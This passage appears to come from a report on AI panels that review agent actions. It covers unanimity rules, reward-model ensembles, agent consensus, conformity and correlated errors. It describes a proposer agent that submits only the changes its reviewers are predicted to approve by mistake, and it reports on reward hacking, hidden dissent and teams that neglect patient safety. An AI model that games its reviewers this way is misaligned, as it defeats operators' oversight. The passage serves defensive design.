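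Behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right, so researchers have to add an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about human preferences, but the same is true for research on language models. Yamin and colleagues assume that the probabilities a model reports are close to its beliefs, and that it is more likely to choose actions with lower expected loss under those beliefs. Both assumptions are reasonable, but if either is wrong, some of the model's mistakes will look like preferences.

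This matters most when a veto protects someone's interests. If Ana's agent accepts a room above a noisy street, the agreement is sound if she doesn't mind noise, but the vote would look the same if the agent had overlooked it, so someone has to ask Ana. The database's operators can check a reviewer more easily, because they can test it on changes whose effects they already know and count its false approvals without learning its preferences.

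### Leaving a margin for error

A team can keep the guarantee if it knows how wrong the learned utilities can be. Suppose a member's learned utility Û(X) is never more than e away from its true utility U(X). If the member accepts an offer only when Û(X) ≥ RU + e, then

U(X) ≥ Û(X) − e ≥ RU

and the offer really is acceptable. The member also has to use the higher threshold for its forbidden list and its demands, because the team's own offers go to the hotel without a final vote. The 2014 proof then works as before, with RU + e in place of RU.

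This safeguard also makes members refuse some good offers. An offer whose true utility is at least RU + 2e always passes, but one between RU and RU + 2e may not. A margin of 0.05 raises Ana's threshold from 0.60 to 0.65, so she still accepts the offer she scored at 0.665. With a margin of 0.10, she would refuse it.

If Carmen and David's scores were estimates that could be off by 0.15, both would need a reservation utility of 0.65 instead of 0.5. Their open combinations would drop from five to two (twin rooms with breakfast, and twin rooms with breakfast and dinner), and the most they could pay for any of them would fall from $320 a night to $205. They would have to refuse the $270 deal they reached earlier. In the 2014 tests, the same increase in reservation utility left dissimilar teams with few deals against the toughest hotel.

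A margin of 0.15 is not excessive for current models. Each dollar on the nightly price is worth 0.0015 on Ana's scale. If an agent's estimates for a $300 room were off by 19% to 45%, the range Ford and colleagues found for hotels, the error would be between 0.09 and 0.20. The actual error may be larger, because their figures are typical errors and the margin has to cover the largest one. Their figures also measure how much a model's answers differ from each other, and the answers may be further than that from what the traveller wants.

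Unstable trade-offs can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent weights two issues equally at 0.5, and a new context makes one 2.47 times as important as the other, the median shift that Trhlik and colleagues found between outcomes. The weights become 0.71 and 0.29. The value of an offer that scores 1 on the favoured issue and 0 on the other then rises from 0.50 to 0.71, although the offer has not changed.

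Designers will rarely know the largest possible error, but they can measure how often the estimates miss by more than a chosen margin and settle for a guarantee that usually holds. If each of four members' estimates misses by more than the margin on 1% of test offers, then all four estimates are within the margin on at least 96% of those offers. That figure applies to offers that resemble the test offers, and a proposer's offers may not, because it doesn't choose them at random.

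### Finding the approvers' mistakes

A proposer that picks whatever its teammates are predicted to approve also picks their mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers wrongly approves 10% of bad database changes, and their errors are independent. All three wrongly approve 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of bad changes. If an agent considers n bad changes whose chances of passing are independent, the probability that at least one would pass is

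1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

This comes to 10% for 100 changes, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000.

An agent that submitted all 1,000 changes would receive hundreds of refusals, and the operators would probably notice. If the agent could predict the votes, it would submit only the change that passes. The operators would see one proposal and three approvals, and might reasonably conclude that the chance of a mistake was only one in a thousand. This can happen even if the agent intends no harm and simply favours changes that are likely to win approval, as Bayesian members of a negotiation team do.

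A margin for error also has to grow with the number of candidates a proposer searches through, because selecting the highest estimate favors overestimates. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true utility of 0.45, and a reviewer's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will be about 0.61 on average, enough to pass a threshold of 0.60. With ten candidates, it would average only about 0.53.

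Real candidates are seldom independent. A thousand slight variations on one change may give the agent only a few real chances to find a mistake, in which case 63% is too high. Real reviewers are seldom independent either, and this raises the risk. If all three made exactly the same mistakes, they would approve 10% of bad changes, and ten independent candidates would have a 65% chance of getting at least one approved.

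Designers can limit how many candidates an agent may generate and require it to log the ones it discards. They can also add a reviewer whose votes the agent never sees. If this reviewer also approved 10% of bad changes and its errors were independent of the other reviewers', it would still stop 90% of the bad changes that got past the first three.

### Going by the lowest score

Developers who train language models face the same selection problem. Training pushes a model towards outputs that its reward model scores highly, including those that get high scores by mistake. Researchers call this reward hacking. A common defence is an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same output.

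Developers who use the lowest score in the ensemble are applying a form of unanimity rule, because the lowest score reaches a threshold only if every score does. The following made-up example shows how this differs from using the average.

| Database change | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, fools two models | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
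| Safe | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Harmful, fools all three | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Of the first two changes, the harmful one has the higher average score, but its lowest score is below the safe one's. When the third change is also available, it ranks first by both measures.

Early experiments supported the lowest-score rule. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a test in which a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question and an ensemble picked the best. A separate "gold" reward model, standing in for human judgement, then scored the winners. With the lowest-score rule, the researchers saw no sign that searching through more answers eventually made the winners worse. Averaging the scores did eventually produce worse winners when a quarter of the ensemble's training labels were wrong. When the researchers trained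 the language model on the scores instead, the lowest-score rule reduced reward hacking, but stopping it completely also required a small penalty for drifting away from the original model.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found limits to this protection. They compared two kinds of reward model ensemble. In one, the members started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random settings of the final training stage. In the other, the members differed from the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns from large amounts of text. The second kind worked better on new outputs, and both beat a single reward model. But neither eliminated reward hacking, because all members shared some errors.

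Recent theory helps explain both results. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models have no shared bias, a language model trained on an ensemble of n of them approaches the best achievable result, with a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√n. Halving the shortfall therefore takes about four times as many reward models. If the reward models share a bias, some of the shortfall remains no matter how many are used.

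Other recent work concerns how to combine the scores. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) explains that a language model trained on the average score quickly finds outputs that, like the first change in the table, only some members score too highly. The lowest-score rule is designed to block such outputs and is still used. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds that rule into a method that learns from people's comparisons without training a separate reward model.

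However, caution can go too far. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) judges a system by the worst reward it could be earning, given what its developers can measure. If nothing limits how bad that reward could be, every system that does something unfamiliar looks equally poor, and comparing them is useless. Likewise, a group of reviewers that assumed the worst about anything new would block every unfamiliar change, including safe ones.

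Adding reviewers therefore helps only as far as they make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) lists failures shared by every member as a limit of ensembles, even when the members were pretrained separately. Buying models from different companies may help less than it seems to. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, and suspect overlapping training data is the cause. Wang and colleagues compared models from ten providers and found that the typical correlation between two models' rankings of question types was about 0.79.

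## Getting language models to settle on one answer

Each reward model in an ensemble scores an output without access to the others' scores. Agents built on language models can usually read each other's answers, and many designers let them talk until they agree, though some groups never do. When a group does agree, its members may have found good reasons to change their answers, or they may have followed the majority.

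### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer it. In each round, the agents proposed numbers with short justifications, saw everyone's proposals, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A group succeeded if all its members then held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

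No agent was faulty, but only 41.6% of the 600 games succeeded.

| What varied | Setting | Games that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Group size | 4 agents | 46.6% |
| | 16 agents | 33.3% |
| Instructions (Qwen3-14B only) | No mention of faulty agents | 75.4% |
| | Warning that some agents may be faulty | 59.1% |

If each group size had the same number of games, the overall rate implies about 45% for groups of eight. Most failed groups ran out of time. The warning alone also doubled the time Qwen3-14B took to agree, so telling reviewers to beware of compromised colleagues may lead to fewer decisions.

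A few lines of code would solve this task. If every agent adopted the lowest starting number, the group would agree after one exchange.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether classical algorithms help language-model agents agree. Theorists proved long ago that when B of N fully connected agents are faulty, a method can guarantee agreement among the others only if N ≥ 3B + 1. Fifteen honest agents can therefore cope with up to seven faulty ones, provided they follow a suitable method. Agents running on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, often failed to agree even when far fewer were faulty. When Anand and Pappas added a filter that removed the B highest and B lowest proposals before each agent saw the rest, nearly every group agreed. In a smaller test with no faulty agents, a filter that removed six proposals from each end raised the success rate from 60%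 to 100%. In a network where agents heard only from their neighbours, most groups agreed without the filter, and adding it helped little.

The faulty agents in these tests pushed for extreme numbers, which the filter is designed to remove. In an approval vote, the filter may remove the one refusal that matters. If two reviewers approve a database change and one refuses, trimming one vote from each end removes the refusal and leaves a single approval.

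### When members want different things

In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) gave 36 agents 50 rounds to agree unanimously on red or blue. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred blue, and each could see only its neighbours' choices. An agent earned £0.20 if everyone agreed on its preferred colour, £0.15 if everyone agreed on the other, and nothing otherwise.

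Either colour is acceptable to every player, because £0.15 is better than nothing. Even so, six open-weight models from 2024 agreed in only 165 of 2,160 games (8%). People in similar experiments succeeded in 18% to 95% of games, depending on the conditions. The newer ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 129 of 180 games (72%), whereas the older models agreed in 2 of 1,080 under the same six conditions. Results from small or old models may therefore be a poor guide to current ones.

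Some of the older models did better when they could send messages to the whole network. Qwen 2.5 3B then agreed in all 30 games and Mistral Large in 28, but three other models still never agreed. When Mistral Large could also send private messages, its successes fell to 13.

ChatGPT 5.6-sol did well partly because its agents readily followed the majority of their neighbours and passed on information about distant parts of the network. But they could still get stuck when the network was divided and each agent's neighbours mostly agreed with it. In a network of nine tight clusters, the agents reached agreement in 18 of 30 games when they could message their neighbours and in none without messages.

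A mediator that hears from every agent avoids this problem, because it could count the preferences, break the 18–18 tie by a fixed rule, and announce a colour in the first round. Leaving the agents to reach agreement themselves favours those that give way easily, which is a bad trait in a reviewer.

### Agreements that come apart

Agents may also change their answers after a majority agrees. In an example from *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three agents answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13. After they exchange their reasoning, the first agent finds its mistake and switches to 13, which becomes the new majority answer. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned the wrong answer, 17.

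In classical agreement protocols, once a majority of machines has accepted a value, it stays accepted. Language models, however, vary widely in how often they revise their answers. When Ruan and colleagues had two models exchange answers to 100 general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B changed 64 of its answers and the stronger DeepSeek-R1 changed one.

Their stopping rule requires α agents to give the same answer for β rounds in a row. With both set to 2, the group above doesn't return 17, because 17 loses its majority in the second round. It returns 13 if the majority for 13 lasts through the third round. Under a unanimity rule, α is the number of agents in the group.

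The rule must also define when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers, but two reviewers can approve "the update" with different versions of the code in mind, so each vote should identify the exact version. Finally, the rule needs a limit on rounds and an outcome for groups that reach it. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes a system that stops when agents have probably agreed, when they probably won't agree, or when they reach a round limit. In the last case, it labels the result "best-effort". For a database change, a best-effort result should count as abstention.

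A lasting agreement can still be wrong. The β setting shows only that the agents have stopped changing their answers.

### Reasons and conformity

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied why agents change their answers. They had five copies of GPT-4o answer exam questions separately. When the copies disagreed on a question, each answered it again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. The next table sorts the changes by the least information from the other copies needed to produce them. There were 5,200 cases, each consisting of one agent's answer to one question.

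| What it took to change the answer | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being asked again | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Reading the others' reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

In 37% of cases, the agent changed its answer without any influence from the others. Of the agents that kept their answer when alone, 29% adopted another agent's answer without seeing any argument for it. Reading the reasoning changed some of the remaining answers, but slightly more of them went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This doesn't prove that arguments are useless, because the agents had probably already corrected the easiest mistakes by then.

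An agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it changed its answer. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, interrupted three small models after they read the other agents' messages but before they wrote anything. Among agents that later changed their answers, 49% to 65% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 13% to 35% of those that reconsidered alone. Many of the written explanations therefore came after the decision. The arguments in the messages still mattered. In one model, a message's reasoning shifted the decision about twice as much as its bare answer did.

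In *Silent Dissent* (2026), between 8% and 90% of agents gave in to a majority, depending on which of four models they ran on. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested conformed, mostly towards answers close to its own. Ten peers often had no more influence than five. An attacker could therefore use a few agents to move a reviewer in small, plausible steps.

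Group labels also affect how often models conform. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when told to reason step by step. Without that instruction, calling the model and its peers "Group Blue" raised the rate to 16.4%, while assigning the peers to "Group Green" lowered it to 4.2%. In people, one ally who gives the right answer sharply reduces conformity, but an ally from the majority's group did not change the models' rate. Mediators should therefore remove names and affiliations from messages, as the 2014 protocol does with proposals.

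Agents can also hide their disagreement. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, compared what agents told the group with what they answered when asked privately. They model discussion with three rates:

- c is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority publicly states the majority's answer.
- a is how often an agent that does so also adopts that answer privately.
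- γ is the net rate at which agents that see disagreement move to the right answer.

In this model, a few agents with the right answer can win over a wrong majority only if c is below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, c* is about 0.55. Raising a to 0.9 lowers c* to 0.4, so the group can tolerate less hidden dissent. In the experiments, groups generally gained less from discussion the further c was above c*. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced hidden dissent, and telling them to value cohesion increased it.

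Turning off the models' reasoning made discussion more useful, which seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning halves conformity. The tasks probably explain the difference. Soffer and colleagues used questions that an agent could answer alone, whereas Mansuri and colleagues split the evidence among the members. With reasoning on, the models in Mansuri and colleagues' study tended to share the evidence that supported their own answers, and they more often came to accept the majority's answer privately.

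### Voting against discussion

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules using groups of three Llama 3 8B agents. Under the unanimity rule, agents talked until all accepted one answer, whereas under simple voting they talked for three rounds and then voted.

| Test | Unanimity | Simple voting |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.2 | 53.3 |
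| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 36.3 | 32.0 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 30.0 | 30.5 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning in several steps) | 58.8 | 58.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 43.4 | 56.2 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 28.2 | 55.2 |

Voting was far better on the last two tests, and the other differences were small. The comparison isn't entirely fair to unanimity, because groups that needed agreement stopped after an average of 1.4 rounds and may have settled too soon. The stricter agreement rules did better on SQuAD questions that have no answer in the text, which is encouraging for a group whose main job is to refuse bad proposals.

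Another rule let agents approve as many answers as they liked. It failed to produce a winner 59% of the time because the agents often approved every answer. This is another reason to test whether AI reviewers avoid casting vetoes.

Larger models may benefit more from discussion. In legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that discussion until consensus generally beat voting for models with at least 30 billion parameters, while voting did better for models with 8 billion. But discussion didn't improve group decisions in the GPT-4o experiment. Majority votes were 77.35% accurate whether the agents had first reconsidered alone or read each other's reasoning, and reading the reasoning used 57% more text.

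*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Agents had agreed too early in 71% of them, compared with 20% of a sample of successful discussions. Many of the problems began in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. Across the failed and successful discussions, agents in a correct minority were more than twice as likely to lose the argument as to win it. Expanding groups from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, but letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 75% to 36% on two sets of questions.

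### Shared responsibility

Agents in a team may also check less than they would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers running on the same Claude model. The agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a safety target for detecting cases and a limit on costs, and no program could meet both.

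Software built by teams running on Claude Mythos Preview had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A team's safety on one task therefore poorly predicts its safety on another.

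Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. They used another model to check the transcripts for whether anyone had tested the finished software, noticed the danger to patients, and tried to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but much less on the recommender.

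Group chat and peer review didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't reliably help either. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought teams back to single-agent levels on the sepsis task, and close to those levels on the recommender for every model except Opus 4.6.

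A unanimity rule also makes every member equally responsible, though these teams didn't decide by unanimous vote. Three database reviewers could each read the code and assume another had tested the backup. One of them should have the explicit job of running the whole change on a copy of the database, while the others keep their vetoes.

### Votes first, then discussion

The evidence favours recording the three reviewers' independent votes before any discussion. Each reviewer examines the change alone, and the mediator stores that reviewer's vote and reasons before showing it the others'. In tests by Kaesberg and colleagues, having every agent draft its own answer first improved results by up to 3.3%.

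Whether the reviewers discuss a change should depend on their first votes. If all three approve, discussion can only add a refusal, so it takes time but can't let a bad change through. If one refuses, discussion can only help the change pass, which is risky because groups tend to settle on the view that most members already hold. In experiments by Batra and colleagues, when three agents began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, they adopted the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

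Sending the objection to the agent that proposed the change is safer. That agent can revise the change or supply missing evidence, and the reviewers can then vote separately again on the new version.

Agents that represent travellers have more to gain from talking, because one of them may suggest a hotel that nobody else had considered. Members that hold different evidence also need to share it, preferably before anyone states an answer. In both cases, the mediator should remove names, limit the discussion to a few rounds, and collect the final votes privately. If the members still disagree after the last round, the group should take no action.

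## Checking what a unanimous vote proves

Reviewers who vote before they talk can't copy each other's mistakes, but a misleading detail can still fool all of them. The value of a unanimous approval depends on how often that happens.

### How shared errors add up

Suppose five models review database changes, and each approves 25% of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five approve a bad change is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

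Now suppose that 20% of the bad changes are deceptive. One might come with a note about a recent backup that nobody can actually restore. Each model approves 85% of the deceptive changes and 10% of the other bad ones, so its overall rate is still 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.25. But the chance that all five approve a bad change is now

0.2 × 0.85⁵ + 0.8 × 0.10⁵ ≈ 0.089

This is about 9%, or 90 times as high as before. Nearly all of these false approvals are deceptive changes.

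| Number of models | All approve a bad change, independent errors | All approve a bad change, 20% deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 3.9% |

With deceptive changes, it would take 33 models to get down to the 0.1% that five independent models achieve.

Testing each model separately would not reveal the problem, because every model approves 25% of bad changes in both cases. The difference comes from how much the difficulty varies between changes. If q is the chance that a model approves a particular bad change, the chance that all n models approve a randomly chosen one is the average of qⁿ. When q varies, this is higher than the nth power of the average q.

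Operators mostly want to know how likely an approved change is to be bad. Suppose 10% of all proposed changes are bad, and the group unanimously approves 80% of the safe ones. If the errors are independent, then by Bayes' rule about 1 in 7,400 unanimously approved changes is bad. With the deceptive changes, the proportion rises to 1 in 82.

### Effective votes

Researchers often summarise shared errors as an effective number of independent votes, using a formula from survey sampling:

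n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always err on the same cases. The result is the number of independent votes whose average would be as precise as the average of the k correlated votes. It stays below 1/ρ no matter how many models the group adds.

In the example, any two models both approve 15.25% of the bad changes, so the correlation between their votes is (0.1525 − 0.25²) / (0.25 × 0.75) = 0.48. The five models therefore provide 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.48), or about 1.7, effective votes, and adding more similar models could not raise this above 2.1.

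In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the models decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer that most of 100 human annotators had chosen counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

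All nine models gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Kohli calculates that only about 0.02% would have been wrong if the models' errors were independent. Unanimity was still informative, because unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for majority answers when at least one model disagreed.

Differences in difficulty between pairs explain little of the overlap. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among pairs on which people disagreed to a similar extent, the average correlation fell to 0.06. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the unshuffled correlation to 0.46. Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous pairs, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. But even on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

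More accurate models can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones.

Effective votes are a useful warning, but they can't replace a count of unanimous errors. Ten models in the database example would be worth 1.9 votes, which suggests a false approval rate of about 7%, although the true rate is 3.9%. The measure can also rise when a panel's decisions become less reliable. Hossain and colleagues altered an answer key so that a group of judges with a similar bias was wrong together on 20% of comparisons, and an estimate based on the judges' votes rose from 3.4 effective votes to 6.0.

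### One model voting eight times

The highest error rates come from a panel whose members were all the same model. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers to each medical exam question from Qwen3-8B, a small model. If the answers differed, the system looked up evidence and asked again, for up to eight rounds. The next table covers questions on which all eight answers matched in the first round.

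| Question set | Unanimous in the first round | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (medicine) | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) describes a test that presented each question eight times with the options in different orders. Even when a language model gave the same answer every time, that answer was wrong in 18% to 22% of cases. Running the same reviewer eight times is therefore a poor substitute for having eight reviewers, and rephrasing the question may not help much either. The test measured how often one model repeats its own mistakes, so its results can't be used to estimate the error rate of a panel of different models.

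In the medical test, MedQA, slower agreement was less reliable. The error rate rose from 13.4% for immediate agreement to 58.2% for agreement in the fourth round. The extra rounds may not have caused the errors, because harder questions probably take longer and the system's instructions pushed the model to converge. Still, a mediator should record whether the reviewers agreed on their first vote or later.

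Wang and colleagues also tried to expose wrong answers by challenging them. After a unanimous vote, their system searched for evidence against the answer, showed it to the model and collected eight new answers. The majority answer changed for 14% to 27% of the wrong answers, depending on the question set, and for 3% to 6% of the right ones. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without showing it evidence changed none of the votes. The same check would be worthwhile for risky database changes, but it left most of the wrong answers unchanged.

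### Different models, same blind spot

Different models can also be wrong together because they receive the same incomplete information. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four open-weight models search 15,600 annual reports filed in the United States for debt covenants with a numerical threshold, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Two other models then read a sample of the reports in full.

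Nearly all the unanimous positives were correct, with a threshold in 138 of the 140 reports sampled. But the readers found a threshold in 16 of 220 reports where all four models had found nothing. After weighting the sample and adding 50 misses found separately, Gun estimates that 5.2% of the unanimous negatives were wrong (95% interval 2.5% to 9.2%). With a narrower definition of a covenant, the estimate falls to about 1%.

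All 16 misses came from rules that applied to every model:

- Five thresholds were outside the passages that the software had selected for the models to read.
- Eight were of a kind that the instructions hadn't asked for.
- Two were formulas, and the software counted only plain numbers.
- All four models found the last one, but a page break kept the software from matching their quotations to the report, so it discarded them.

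Swapping one of the models for another developer's would have fixed none of these. Comparing the models' outputs could not have revealed them either, as Gun proves algebraically. The proof treats each output as the sum of the truth, an error that all the models share, and an error of the model's own. Subtracting one output from another cancels the truth and the shared error, leaving only the difference between the models' own errors.

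If database reviewers all read the same summary of a change and the summary leaves out a table, they could all miss a problem with that table. Each reviewer should be able to inspect the change and the database directly.

### When unanimity is strong evidence

Unanimous panels have also done very well. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave test questions to Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model answered every question once, without seeing the others' work.

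| Test | Majority accuracy, all questions | Questions with a unanimous answer | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% |
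| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |

The MATH-500 result is solid because the panel was unanimous on 425 questions and wrong on only two of them. The two AIME results cover just 16 unanimous answers in total, so the true error rate could be as high as 17%. The GPQA figure is also uncertain because it rests on 26 unanimous answers, six of which were marked wrong. Liu found that two of those six were correct but in a format the grading program didn't recognise. Counting them as correct would raise the accuracy to 85%.

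Liu also tested the panel on programming tasks, which are closer to reviewing database changes. The four models' programs produced identical outputs on 147 of 164 tasks, and 95.2% of those programs passed a separate set of tests. On the other 17 tasks, where the outputs differed, 52.9% of the programs passed.

A large panel can share many errors and still rarely be unanimously wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer for at most 1.6%. A unanimity rule would also have let any one of the 15 block a correct answer.

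### Why the results differ

The number of possible wrong answers partly explains the contrast between mathematics and other subjects. Two models that make different mistakes in a calculation usually end up with different numbers, so the panel disagrees. Multiple-choice questions have fewer possible wrong answers. In an approval vote on a bad change, every mistaken reviewer gives the same answer by voting "yes".

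Liu gives a formula for the chance that all M models agree on a wrong answer:

P = s^M × ∏ [((1 − a)c + j) / (c + j)], for j = 0 to M − 1, with c = 1/ρ − 1

Here a is the models' average accuracy, and s is the chance that a mistaken model picks the most tempting wrong answer. In an approval vote, s is 1. For the five database reviewers, with a = 0.75 on bad changes and ρ = 0.48, the formula gives 7.6%. This is close to the 8.9% calculated earlier, although the formula assumes that difficulty varies smoothly rather than falling into two distinct groups. If s were 0.5, as it might be for a question with many possible answers, the result would be 0.24%.

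Designers can use this to make agreement more informative. Besides voting, each reviewer could predict exactly how many records a change will delete. Five matching predictions of 1,204 records are stronger evidence than five approvals, provided the reviewers didn't get the number from the same summary.

Models can also agree on a wrong answer because they share a convention. On one GPQA question, all four of Liu's models gave the energy per mole, as textbooks usually do, when the expected answer was per gram. Another question described an absorption line, and all four models linked it to the hydrogen signal that astronomers most often associate with such lines. Similarly, reviewers that have learned what "temp" usually means could all approve deleting a database table named "temp_bookings", even if it holds the only copy of live reservations.

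Finally, when panel members rarely make errors, they rarely make the same error. On MATH-500, the majority was already right on 95.6% of questions. Operators can therefore expect unanimity to be most reliable for the routine changes where they need it least.

### Do models from different developers err differently?

Using models from several developers is the usual way to reduce shared errors, but the measured benefit is small. Two more studies compare models within and across families (groups of related models, usually from one developer). *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models from eight families on questions about images and found that together they were worth about three independent votes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used probes to read true-or-false judgments from the internal activity of 15 open-weight models. The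 next table gives the average correlation between two models' errors. The studies used different tasks and measures, so only comparisons within each row are meaningful.

| Study | Same family or developer | Different families or developers |
|---|---|---|
| Bugaud | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Liu | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.42 |

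Even a clear drop in correlation may prevent few false approvals. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two reviewers each approve 25% of bad changes, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their joint false approvals from 13.0% to 11.1%. Lowering each reviewer's error rate to 20% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce joint false approvals to 9.8%. Gorbett and colleagues saw a similarly weak effect when they compared pairs from different families with pairs from the same family. With one type of probe, cross-family pairs jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims and same-family pairs accepted 9.8%. With another type, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse.

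Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation much more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, so giving each a veto would probably block many safe changes. A voter that follows fixed rules, like the one in LogAct, may be a better addition, because its errors don't come from training on text and it can be limited to checking for a few clear dangers.

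Before they have any test cases, designers can also look for models that work differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. To estimate how much structure two models' answers shared, they measured how well a compression program could shorten the answers together, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Pairs that shared less structure were somewhat less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests.

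Panels of five chosen this way gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable panels. When at least four of the five had to agree, the chosen panels answered fewer questions but were no more accurate on those they answered. For a group with a strict approval rule, the method may therefore mainly increase abstention.

### Testing a panel on known cases

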